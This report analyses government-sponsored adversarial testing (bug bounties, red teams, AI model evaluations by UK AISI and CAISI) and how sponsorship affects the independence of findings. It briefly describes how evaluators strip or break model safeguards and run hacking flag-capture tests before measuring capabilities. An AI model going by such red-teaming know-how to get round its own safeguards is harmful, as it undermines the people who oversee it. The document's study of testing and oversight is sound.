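# Government sponsorship of adversarial testing and the independence of findings

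## What government-sponsored testing is and what independence means

Adversarial testing means trying to make a system fail or misbehave, as an attacker would, to learn its weaknesses. Governments arrange such tests on their own computer networks, on voting machines and, since 2023, on AI models. An agency may use its own staff, hire contractors, invite the public to try, or persuade a company to let officials attack a product before its release. Government backing gives testers access to systems that a private researcher could not lawfully or practically reach. It also gives the government some say over what they attack, what they conclude and who reads the findings.

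State-sponsored attacks on a system raise two separate questions, whether anyone can trust the findings and whether the people who could fix the system will hear them. Testers can write an honest report that those people never see, and a minister can act within days on a report by testers who never examined the worst part of the system.

### Forms of test

A tax office with a website where people file their returns might order a penetration test, the most ordinary kind of test available to it. It hires a security firm for two weeks, names the website as the target, and gets back a list of the weaknesses the firm used to break in. A test's scope is the set of systems, risks and methods it may cover, and here the scope is one website.

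A red team is a chosen group of testers who act as attackers under agreed rules, usually with a specific goal. If the tax office tells its red team to reach the system that pays refunds, the team may ignore the website and send a clerk a forged email. Success proves that one route exists but gives little indication of how many others there are, so a red team's report is a poor list of the system's flaws.

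The office could also run a bug bounty, an open or invited contest in which it pays outsiders for each valid flaw they report. A student who entered and found a way to read a neighbour's return would collect a fee. Or the office could set up a vulnerability disclosure programme, a standing channel through which anyone may report a flaw without being prosecuted, usually for no payment. A student who came across the same flaw while filing a return could report it there at any time of year.

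AI models need a further form of testing, the capability evaluation, because people often worry as much about a model helping attackers as about attacks on the model itself. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the AI Security Institute, Britain's government testing body, describes one common format. Evaluators hide a "flag" in a target computer system, give the model software tools, and see whether it can reach the flag. A model that succeeds has shown some skill at hacking, and a program can score the result.

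The institute also uses expert red teaming. Specialists either walk a model through the known steps of a task, such as a particular crime, or start from a broad aim such as "make a lot of money" and see how far the model gets. They usually run each scenario only once, so a single failure is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. A refusal is also weak evidence, since the model may still be able to answer. Developers give models safeguards, the training and filters that make them refuse harmful requests, so evaluators often try to break these before measuring what a model can do. Testing done before the developer releases the model is called a pre-deployment evaluation.

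### The American and British AI testing bodies

The American body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a change that the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". In autumn 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but this report uses "CAISI" for all years. The likely reason for the new name is a presidential order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch, which Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* mentions.

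Developers work with CAISI voluntarily. A June 2026 executive order asks them to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

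The British body, UK AISI, started as the Frontier AI Taskforce. The government launched it as the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to have technical expertise "in the heart of government", in the words of the institute's *Apply to join AISI*. It has been called the AI Security Institute since 14 February 2025. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up that department in July 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) assigned the institute to the Cabinet Office, which serves the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government.

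UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, so it relies on developers' goodwill. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes how little protection that gives. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days.

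### Who does what in a test

Every test has a sponsor, which commissions, pays for or arranges it, and a tester, who carries out the attack. The system owner is the organisation whose system is attacked, such as an agency, a voting machine vendor or an AI developer. There is also a recipient of the findings, and it helps to identify the recipient early because the person who can repair a flaw is often not the person who can take the system out of use. In the tax office's penetration test, the office is sponsor, owner and recipient, and only the tester comes from outside. When UK AISI evaluates a model, it is the sponsor and tester, the developer is the owner, and both the developer and the government receive the results, which may or may not be made public.

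One government can stand in several of these places, and it can have further interests in the outcome:

- As owner, it learns about failures for which its own managers must answer.
- As certifier, it may already have approved the machine that the testers have just broken. An election office in that position has to explain its earlier decision as well as the flaw.
- As customer, it has good reason to want the truth, at least until it signs the contract. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI will support AI evaluation when the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, procures AI.
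- As promoter of an industry, it wants the industry's products to look good.
- As a user of flaws, it may want some of them to stay open. An intelligence agency that can spy through a hole in widely used software loses that route once the vendor repairs it.

CAISI's official duties include both promoting and testing American AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's primary point of contact in the government and as leader of unclassified evaluations of national security risks. The centre must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", help ensure American dominance of international standards, and assess the systems of foreign adversaries. Some of these duties become harder after a harsh finding about an American model and easier after one about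 a Chinese model. This doesn't prove that any particular result is wrong, but results that suit the sponsor need closer checking.

Britain's 2026 reorganisation made the Cabinet Office responsible for AI strategy and public-sector AI adoption as well as for UK AISI, the institute that tests AI. Jade Leung held roles in both policy and testing until the end of September 2026, as the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI and UK AISI's chief technology officer. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits Leung's work as adviser with supporting economic growth as well as national security. Leung still has a dual role, as the institute's vice-chair and an adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. This overlap is probably both a conflict of interest and the shortest path from a test result to the prime minister.

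### What the state brings

Testers need permission before they attack a system. The Computer Misuse Act in Britain and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in the United States make it a crime to enter a computer without authorisation, and a good motive does not by itself make the entry lawful. A government can authorise attacks on the systems it owns, and its prosecutors can promise not to charge testers who act in good faith. It still needs a private company's consent to test that company's unreleased model.

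A government also has secret information that testers need. To judge whether a model would help somebody build a chemical weapon, a tester has to know which steps are hard and who is trying to build one, and states classify much of that. UK AISI's evaluators say that detailed modelling of a risk often requires highly sensitive information about paths to harm and the people who might take them. CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments, with evaluators from across the government. But outsiders who learn that a model passed a classified test cannot check how difficult the test was.

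The third advantage is access to unreleased systems. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that by May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards. This advantage is less exclusive than the other two because UK AISI faces growing competition from American nonprofits and other public bodies, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

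Finally, governments can pay for tests that no company would profit from. They need not charge the system owner, so the tester doesn't have to depend on the owner's fees. But governments differ a good deal in how much money they provide. CAISI's allocation is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

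### The British case for government testing

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), UK AISI's founding paper, argued that developers did their own safety research but followed no common standard. Most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them, and governments and other outsiders could not verify the results. According to the paper, a government body could provide outside evaluations that were publicly accountable and "independent of commercial pressures". The paper also argued that only governments could run tests bearing on national security, because these required sensitive knowledge, and that a government that did not understand the technology would regulate it badly.

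These points are not equally strong reasons for government testing. The lack of verification is a strong reason for outside testing, but a university or nonprofit with enough access could do that too. The need for secrecy is the better reason to involve a state. The claim about commercial pressure holds only to the extent that the state has no stake in the industry's success, and according to the same paper, the institute was expected to "pave the way for increased adoption of advanced AI" in Britain. A defender could answer that people adopt what they trust and that only honest tests earn trust. That argument works over the long run, but it is less reassuring when a bad result arrives just before a large investment announcement.

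According to the paper, UK AISI would not be a regulator, would not label any system "safe" and would not be responsible for release decisions. The institute's evaluators later added that the science was not yet mature enough for their tests to serve as certificates.

### Independence of selection, judgement and publication

To judge how independent a test is, it is useful to ask separately whether the testers are free to choose what they test, to decide which findings are valid, and to publish them. These questions are more informative than the common criterion of whether the testers work for the system owner. A bug bounty hunter, for example, may never have met anyone at the sponsor's office, but the sponsor still sets the scope, decides which reports count as valid and may forbid the hunter to publish.

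Independence of selection is the testers' freedom to choose what to test. UK AISI's evaluators count the choice of risks among the things that make outside testing legitimate, but ministers have a say in that choice. The institute's 2023 founding paper listed "biased outputs and reasoning" and discrimination under societal impacts, one of its four priorities for early evaluations. In 2025 the minister who renamed the institute told the UK Parliament that it concentrated on serious risks relevant to security, and that free speech and the question of what is biased or discriminatory were not central to its work. The minister said this had always been the team's focus, and bias had indeed never been the main priority. An elected government is entitled to set a public body's remit, but readers should know who set it, and should not assume a system is unbiased because a report doesn't mention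 bias.

Independence of judgement is the freedom to reach one's own conclusions from the results. It is the hardest of the three to see from outside, since pressure from an employer, a funder or the system owner may not show in the text. Voluntary access adds another pressure. UK AISI's evaluators describe their job as both verifying companies' claims and acting as a "constructive partner" to developers, and a partner who needs access to the next model has some reason to be gentle about the current one. Evaluators can best protect their independence by showing enough of the method and the raw results for somebody else to reach a different conclusion.

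Independence of publication is the freedom to make findings public, even if after a delay. Under coordinated disclosure, for example, testers tell the system owner about a flaw first and the public after an agreed time, so that the owner can fix the flaw before attackers exploit it. Testers lack this independence if a sponsor or owner can withhold a report permanently, because readers then see only the findings that the sponsor or owner chose to release. Testers can also lose this freedom while testing continues. In 2026, CAISI stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

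### Why action is a separate matter

Even if testers had all three freedoms in full, the system owner could still read their report and do nothing. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found Britain in roughly this position. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the committee praised UK AISI's work but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ". It listed ten gaps in the British system, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. More independence for the testers would not fill that gap, because filling it takes someone with authority over the system and a duty to respond.

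A tester's closeness to government counts against its independence but can help its warnings get heard. On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham. He read passages aloud to a parliamentary committee the next day, according to the transcript published by Byrne (2026) in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, and released the whole letter that afternoon. The institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Few outside laboratories could get a prime minister to read out their warnings within a day. Burnham called for a G20 agreement in 2027 to keep AI working for humanity's benefit, but the letter itself does not oblige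 any developer to change a model.

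## Choosing who appoints, pays and supervises the testers

Whoever sets up a test has to decide early who chooses the testers, who pays them and who can dismiss them. The best evidence that these choices change findings comes from an experiment on factory pollution in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to file a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who is supposed to visit in three seasons, take readings, and report to both the factory and the state's pollution regulator. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. The trial included all 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions and covered the 2009 and 2010 audits.

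Under the old rules, many auditors probably did not take all the readings, because plants paid too little for audits. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. The rules themselves looked strict. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years running, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report.

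The researchers left 240 plants under the old system and changed four things for the other 233:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees. This covered the cost of measurement and left a small profit.
- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
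- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers subtracted the college's reading from the auditor's and divided by the standard deviation of the colleges' readings, then averaged the results over water and air. A score of zero meant a perfect match. The more accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the worst quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

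Late in the second year the colleges also took surprise readings at plants under the old system. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but only 41% of the colleges' readings were within it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where they would attract little notice, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

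Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new arrangement cut that share by about 80% but did not eliminate false reporting. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants in the new scheme, so the improvement did not come from more honest audit firms signing up. Plants in the new scheme also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants cut theirs most. The regulator sometimes had violators' electricity disconnected, which gave plants a reason to reduce pollution.

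The experiment introduced all four changes together, so it cannot show how much the source of payment mattered by itself. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another, because a plant could bribe its assigned auditor if there were no repeat checks, and auditors could still attract work by being lenient if they were not randomly assigned.

### What carries over to security testing

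The researchers warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors, and security differs from pollution in how well a second test can check the first. A chimney has a true emission level, which someone else can measure again ten days later. If a second red team breaks into a system that the first failed to enter, the first team may have been dishonest, but it may also have been unlucky or short of time.

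A sponsor can partly get around this by planting known flaws in a copy of the system and counting how many the testers report. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical contract of this kind, in which the person paying secretly changes something and checks whether the agent reports it. Planted flaws would expose a tester who didn't look, but they would be a weaker test of skill at finding flaws the sponsor never imagined.

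Random assignment also needs a reasonable number of qualified testers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year. Far fewer organisations can judge whether an unreleased AI model would help someone build a biological weapon, even counting the independent evaluators that developers now give access to.

The largest difference is how much whoever controls the central pool wants accurate findings. Gujarat's regulator wanted accurate readings, and a bad reading embarrassed the factory. A government that pays for a test of its own election equipment, or of a product it hopes to see exported, may want accuracy less. The experiment is therefore good evidence against letting the system owner choose and pay its testers, and against relying on the threat of being struck off to keep them honest. It is much weaker evidence that public money makes testers independent, because none of the testers were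 paid by a government body with a stake in the findings.

### Voting machine laboratories

American voting machine testing is structured almost like the system that failed in Gujarat. Under the Help America Vote Act of 2002, the Election Assistance Commission (EAC), a small federal agency, accredits private laboratories after NIST has evaluated them. A vendor seeking federal certification for a machine hires an accredited laboratory and pays its fees. The laboratory sends its report to the EAC, which decides whether to certify the machine.

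The fixed federal standard lists what to test, so a laboratory has less freedom than a red team. But a laboratory can still test carelessly or skip a step, as the case of Ciber suggests. Ciber, a Colorado company, had tested the software of much of the country's voting equipment under an earlier programme run by an association of state election directors. When the Election Assistance Commission took over in 2006, it refused Ciber interim accreditation. Its reviewers had found that the company did not follow its own quality-control procedures and could not document that it was carrying out all the required tests. The commission did not announce the refusal, and the public learned of it from the New York Times in January 2007, after a national election in which many people had voted on machines that Ciber had passed.

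Nobody proved that Ciber had cut corners to please vendors, and disorganisation would explain the missing records just as well. The commission was judging the laboratory by its paperwork, and no outside body had repeated a sample of its tests, so outsiders could not tell which of the old results were sound. Refusing accreditation affected Ciber's future work but left the machines it had already approved in use.

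In 2007, Representative Rush Holt proposed a scheme much like Gujarat's. His bill, H.R. 811, which did not become law, would have made vendors pay testing fees into an account held by the EAC, which would then have chosen the laboratory, at random as far as practicable. Vendors would still have paid for the testing, but no laboratory could have won their business by being lenient.

### The Pentagon's test director

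The US Defense Department instead employs its chief tester as a public official with legal protection. Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, when many members suspected that the armed services were too lenient when testing weapons they wanted to buy. The director oversees realistic trials of major weapons, including attacks on their computer systems.

Under the statute, the president appoints a civilian director with the Senate's consent and "without regard to political affiliation". The president may dismiss the director but must tell both houses of Congress why. The director reports directly to the Secretary of Defense, and no official between them may review or approve the findings. The director also sends an annual report to Congress and to the secretary, who can add comments. Few testers have as much power over the owner of the system they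 test as the director does, because a major weapon normally cannot enter full production until the director has reported on whether the trials were adequate and the weapon works.

None of this guarantees the office a minimum size. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, roughly half its previous staff, and ended its contractor support. In his memorandum, he called much of the work redundant and estimated savings of more than $300 million a year. The office's legal duties did not change, so about half as many people must do the same work without the contractors who did much of the analysis. They will probably observe fewer trials closely and write less detailed reports. Congress would find this harder to detect than the dismissal of a director, because flaws that the staff had no time to look for may go unnoticed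 for years.

### Who runs CAISI

CAISI has no such statute. The Commerce Department set it up on its own authority, and Congress has never formally authorised it, as FedScoop pointed out. Three people led the centre within about three months in 2026.

In April the department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, then almost immediately replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), a Commerce official says the department decided to "move in a different direction" while Burns was still completing onboarding. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed Burns four days into the job, partly out of antipathy towards Anthropic. The company had refused the Pentagon unrestricted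 use of its models, and Hegseth had declared it a supply chain risk. The department's account gives no reason for the change, so it doesn't rule out Transformer's.

Fall resigned in July. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head and was still doing both jobs in November. That month, the Associated Press reported in a story carried by ABC News, citing two anonymous former government officials, that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

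Other agencies had meanwhile gained a good deal of control over AI testing. According to a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026), the June 2026 executive order directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, to run a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability and to decide which models count as "covered". The NSA's director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. CAISI's scientists may still run tests, but officials at other agencies make several of the decisions about what happens as a result.

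### The scientific integrity policy

Government scientists under political pressure can sometimes point to a rule that forbids it. On 19 August 2026, the Commerce Department dropped part of its rule. Its January 2025 policy had required that findings "are not suppressed, delayed, or altered for political purposes". NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* compared the two versions and found that the new one omits this requirement and no longer lists "protection from inappropriate influence" as a hallmark of scientific integrity. Most of the experts NPR interviewed were worried about the census, and the department did not respond to NPR's questions.

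The change almost certainly applies to CAISI too. The Department of Commerce's *Scientific Integrity* (2026) covers everyone who does or manages science in any of the department's bureaus and offices, and its definition of science includes engineering and "evaluation science". NIST, CAISI's parent agency, may have its own integrity policy, but that policy must not conflict with the department's.

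The new order still prohibits falsification, which includes "changing or omitting data or results" so that the record misrepresents the research. An official who rewrote a model's test scores would break that rule. But staff who objected to an official withholding an accurate report until after an election could previously have cited an explicit ban, and would now have to argue that the delay breached the order's general commitment to honesty, objectivity and transparency.

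They might also have to make the argument to people chosen by management. If a unit has no procedure of its own, the department's integrity officer decides whether to investigate, picks five department employees for the panel and makes the final determination. That officer reports to the Deputy Secretary. Complaints about people directly under the Secretary or Deputy Secretary go to the inspector general, which is better. The order applies to people working at or with the department, so it probably wouldn't apply to a White House aide who pressured CAISI.

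CAISI lost less than it might seem. The old ban was still in force in June, when the administration told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations. Perhaps nobody regarded secrecy on national security grounds as a political purpose, or perhaps the ban was never very effective. The loss is clearer for an individual scientist who wants written grounds for refusing an order.

### UK AISI's people and money

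Like CAISI, UK AISI has no statute of its own. Ministers renamed and moved it without an Act of Parliament, and they could presumably shrink or close it the same way. It has had more money, more people and steadier political support than CAISI. Transformer puts its staff at more than three times CAISI's.

Transformer puts the ratio of British to American funding at almost six to one, while the Associated Press puts it at eight to one. Most of the disagreement is about the American figure. The Associated Press counts only CAISI's regular $10 million a year. Transformer arrives at about $15 million for 2026 because it adds half of a $10 million loan that CAISI is spreading over two years. The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. The two sources imply similar British budgets, roughly $80 million for the Associated Press and $90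 million for Transformer. The lower American figure is probably better for judging independence, since a loan that runs out in two years can't support permanent staff.

UK AISI's extra funding seems to help it find more vulnerabilities. Transformer notes that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. But developers write those documents, and CAISI may have reported flaws that they left out.

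Both centres recruit from the companies whose models they test. Jade Leung worked at OpenAI before joining UK AISI, and Geoffrey Irving joined from Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, previously led model alignment work at OpenAI. UK AISI also has ties to intelligence. A former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025.

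A government probably has to staff such a centre with people from the companies that build frontier models, because that is where most people who know how to test them learned to do it. These testers may go easy on former colleagues or a possible future employer. A sponsor can reduce that risk by keeping them away from their old employer's models for a year or two and publishing who worked on each evaluation. Intelligence staff bring a different problem, since their former agency may want to exploit a flaw they find. Excluding someone from the whole job because a former employer is out of favour, as the White House reportedly did with Burns, does not protect independence, and it gives the remaining staff reason to believe that their careers depend on the administration's quarrels.

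### Closeness to the White House

Critics of CAISI's reported new arrangement fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry. Others told the Associated Press that coming closer to President Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

The second view deserves serious consideration, because CAISI's distance from the White House has worked against it. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models only days before the Commerce Department blocked them, yet Transformer found that its evaluations had little influence on the decision. The people who mattered were those the president listens to. Britain's experience with Leung's dual role also supports this view.

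There is so far no public evidence that anyone in the White House has changed a CAISI finding, but there is evidence of interference with the centre's leadership and publications. Some of the unease comes from the president's own party. In June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the administration to let CAISI keep working and, "to the extent possible", publishing. The centre's funding allocation had not risen when the Associated Press described the new arrangement, though the arrangement had only just begun.

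Much of the disagreement goes away if the testers' access to the White House is separated from White House control over their findings. CAISI's director could have the right to brief the president's staff on any finding, without those staff having the right to edit it. The Pentagon's test director has roughly this arrangement with the Secretary of Defense. An informal reporting line is close to the worst way of getting access, because it leaves no record of what the White House saw in draft or asked the testers to change. A sponsor who wants both influence and credibility should set out the reporting line in writing and keep every draft sent through it.

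### The bills to put CAISI in statute

The proposal that has advanced furthest is H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text prepared for the committee's vote, would establish the centre within NIST by law. Transformer argues that this would help protect the centre from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish.

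That is much less true of the director than of the institution. The Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's head, would appoint the director. The text sets no fixed term, does not limit dismissal and does not require anyone to give Congress a reason, so a secretary could legally repeat the events of April 2026.

The bill is better on access to policymakers. The director would have a place in any White House process on AI policy between agencies and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The director would also have discretion over publication, because the bill says the director "may" release an evaluation, following NIST's internal review procedures where practicable. A director could cite that clause against an order to stay silent, but would have to be prepared to be fired. Anything a developer supplied could be made public only with the developer's consent,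 and no government could use it to regulate that developer's related activity. Testing would remain voluntary.

Money was the main dispute in committee. The bill authorises up to $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, though Congress need not appropriate any of it, and lets the centre hire up to 15 technical experts under special pay rules. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. Transformer attributes the lower figure to a House rule that stops bills exceeding a limit set by the Appropriations Committee. The bill would expire five years after enactment, so if it became law before October 2027, the centre's legal basis would lapse before the end of fiscal year 2032, the last year of authorised funding.

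The Great American AI Act, a larger draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would authorise $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, as FedScoop reported, and move CAISI out of NIST while keeping it in the Commerce Department. The centre would license private auditors of AI models, giving it power over other testers. But the Commerce Secretary would again appoint its director, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). The draft would also override many state AI laws, which lost it most Democrats' support. Its sponsors then began to pursue the parts separately. One of these, a bill on audits and transparency reports for developers, was introduced in the House on 23 July, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026).

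The Senate bill, S. 3952, would also create the centre within NIST. Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), an unofficial summary, says the bill would require reports and audits by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, and by an inspector general. Adding these outside checks to the House text would be useful, but they would review the centre's conduct after the fact and would not make its director's job more secure.

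The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 by 29 votes to none on 25 June 2026, but it still needed to pass the full House and the Senate. None of these bills is known to have become law by early December. Any bill that has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

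## Deciding what is tested

Even if a law protected CAISI's director from dismissal, someone else could choose which systems the centre tests. A sponsor can let testers use any method, reach any conclusion and publish everything, and still influence the findings by deciding what they attack. Findings about the systems a sponsor chose are poor evidence about the ones it left out, especially if it chose systems because they were easy or safe to test.

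Suppose an agency runs 100 systems. Ten are public websites with two flaws each, and the other 90 are internal systems with 20 flaws each. Testers attack the ten websites and report all 20 flaws. The agency fixes them and truthfully announces that it has repaired every flaw the testers found. Those 20 flaws are about 1% of the 1,820 across its systems. If the agency had picked ten systems at random, they would on average have included one website and nine internal systems, with 182 flaws in total. Multiplying the number of flaws in the sample by ten would then have given a fair estimate of the total.

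Sponsors rarely choose targets at random, often for good reasons. An attack might crash a system that a hospital or a warship needs, and some systems hold secrets that few testers are allowed to see. But outsiders can't tell whether a sponsor left a system out because it was fragile or because the results would have been embarrassing.

### Hack the Pentagon

The US Defense Department ran the federal government's first bug bounty, Hack the Pentagon, from 18 April to 12 May 2016. According to the Department of Defense's *“Hack the Pentagon” Fact Sheet* (2016), hackers had legal consent to attack only five public websites, among them the department's main news site. Email, internal networks and weapons were out of scope.

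The department also restricted who could take part. More than 1,400 people applied, and they had to pass background checks (Lemos, 2016, *Pentagon Bug Bounty Contest Uncovers at Least 100 Vulnerabilities*). HackerOne, the company that ran the contest, could quickly bring in another firm to do the checks. Using an intermediary also reassured hackers who feared that the Pentagon wanted their details for a database, according to *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites* by the US Digital Service, the government technology team behind the project.

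Vetting also affects who takes part, since some good hackers will not give their personal details to a military contractor. It probably mattered less here than the choice of targets, because 250 people still sent in at least one report. The first report arrived 13 minutes after the contest opened. Of the 1,189 reports, the department accepted 138 as valid and unique. Its earlier penetration tests had missed all 138 flaws, which its staff then fixed. The contest cost $150,000, about half of which went to the hackers.

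This is good evidence that a crowd of outsiders can find flaws in a public website that hired testers miss, but it shows little else. The fact sheet says that the pilot "only tested the crowdsourced security concept against public facing websites", then predicts success with "many or all" of the department's other security challenges. The pilot provided no evidence for that prediction. The department also planned to take defensive action if hackers strayed out of scope. That was sensible, but it gave hackers good reason not to follow any route they noticed from a news site to something more important.

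### What the cost per finding hides

The bounty cost $150,000 and produced 138 valid findings, or about $1,087 per finding. The department estimated that an outside firm would have charged more than $1 million for a comparable audit. If that is right, the bounty was much cheaper for those five websites, but officials who want to show that a new programme saved money have little reason to keep such an estimate low.

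The Pentagon ran a contest with a much wider scope, Hack U.S., from 4 to 11 July 2022. The Record's *Pentagon bug bounty program turns up nearly 350 vulnerabilities* lists 648 reports, 349 of which officials judged "actionable", and payouts of $75,000 in bounties and $35,000 in bonuses and awards. The $110,000 total works out to about $315 per actionable report. It excludes the cost of running the contest, so the comparable figure for 2016 is the roughly $75,000 that hackers received, or about $543 per valid finding.

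| | Hack the Pentagon, 2016 | Hack U.S., 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 24 days | One week |
| Scope | Five public websites | Everything in the department's disclosure programme |
| Reports | 1,189 | 648 |
| Valid or actionable | 138 (12%) | 349 (54%) |
| Paid to hackers | About $75,000 | $110,000 |
| Payout per valid or actionable report | About $543 | About $315 |

On these figures, the average cost per flaw fell by about 42%, but the department did not necessarily get better value. A wider scope let hackers spread out, so they were probably less likely to report the same flaws as each other and more likely to find an easy target. The contest offered rewards for critical and high-severity flaws. If lesser flaws earned nothing, they lowered the average, because they still counted towards the 349. "Actionable" may also be a looser standard than "valid and unique".

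A low cost per finding can be a bad sign. Hackers find flaws quickly in a neglected system and slowly in a well-defended one, so the cost per finding tends to rise as security improves. An official could lower it by adding neglected websites to the scope.

Systems outside the scope don't affect the cost per finding. Congressional auditors found in 2018 that the Pentagon's weapons were often easy to hack, but the Pentagon would have reported the same $315 if they had been secure. Anyone who uses cost per finding to judge a programme should also ask how many of the organisation's important systems were in scope, how long testers spent on each and how serious the flaws were.

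### Bounties on internal systems

The Pentagon later let outsiders attack more sensitive targets. USDS's *Hack the Pentagon* describes two contracts, the first of which had HackerOne's hackers test public sites. In Hack the Army, which ran for three weeks from 30 November 2016, 371 people registered to attack recruiting websites and reported 118 flaws previously unknown to the department. An attacker who combined some of them could have caused a serious breach.

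The second contract, with a company called Synack, covered internal systems and was open only to closely vetted researchers. Its first challenge began in January 2017 and targeted a mechanism for moving files between sensitive networks. Eighty researchers spent more than 2,500 hours on it in total and found "a number of extremely critical issues".

The official account gives neither the number of those issues nor the price, so nobody can calculate a cost per finding for what was probably the more important test. A ranking of the bounties by that measure would leave it out. The challenge also suggests that a sponsor can widen the scope safely by keeping a large, lightly vetted crowd on public websites and giving a small, closely vetted group access to the systems an enemy would most like to reach.

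A later contest, Hack the Proxy, covered virtual private networks, virtual desktops and the proxies that relay traffic between networks. Hackers found 31 flaws, one critical and nine high-severity, according to HSToday's *Cyber Command's Bug Bounty Program Uncovers More Than 30 Vulnerabilities*. That is fewer than the 138 found on the news and media sites in 2016, but these systems help control access to other networks, so one serious flaw in them could matter more than dozens on a public website.

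### The standing disclosure programme

In November 2016 the department opened a vulnerability disclosure programme, which the Department of Defense Cyber Crime Center (DC3) operates. Hackers can report flaws all year round, which DC3 contrasts with short bounties. At first they could report flaws only in public-facing websites. In January 2021 the department extended the programme to all its publicly accessible information systems, as DC3's *Vulnerability Disclosure Program* explains, and gave researchers a legal safe harbour for reporting flaws in them.

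By the end of April 2026 the programme had logged 59,698 "vulnerabilities" from 5,749 researchers, according to DC3's *Bug Bytes April 2026* (2026). That figure almost certainly counts every submission, since the newsletter lists only 33,086 actionable reports, about 55% of the total. The smaller number is a better measure of how much the programme has found. Some of the finds are serious, such as the unsecured interface discovered by the newsletter's researcher of the month, which exposed user names and scrambled passwords, including those of administrators.

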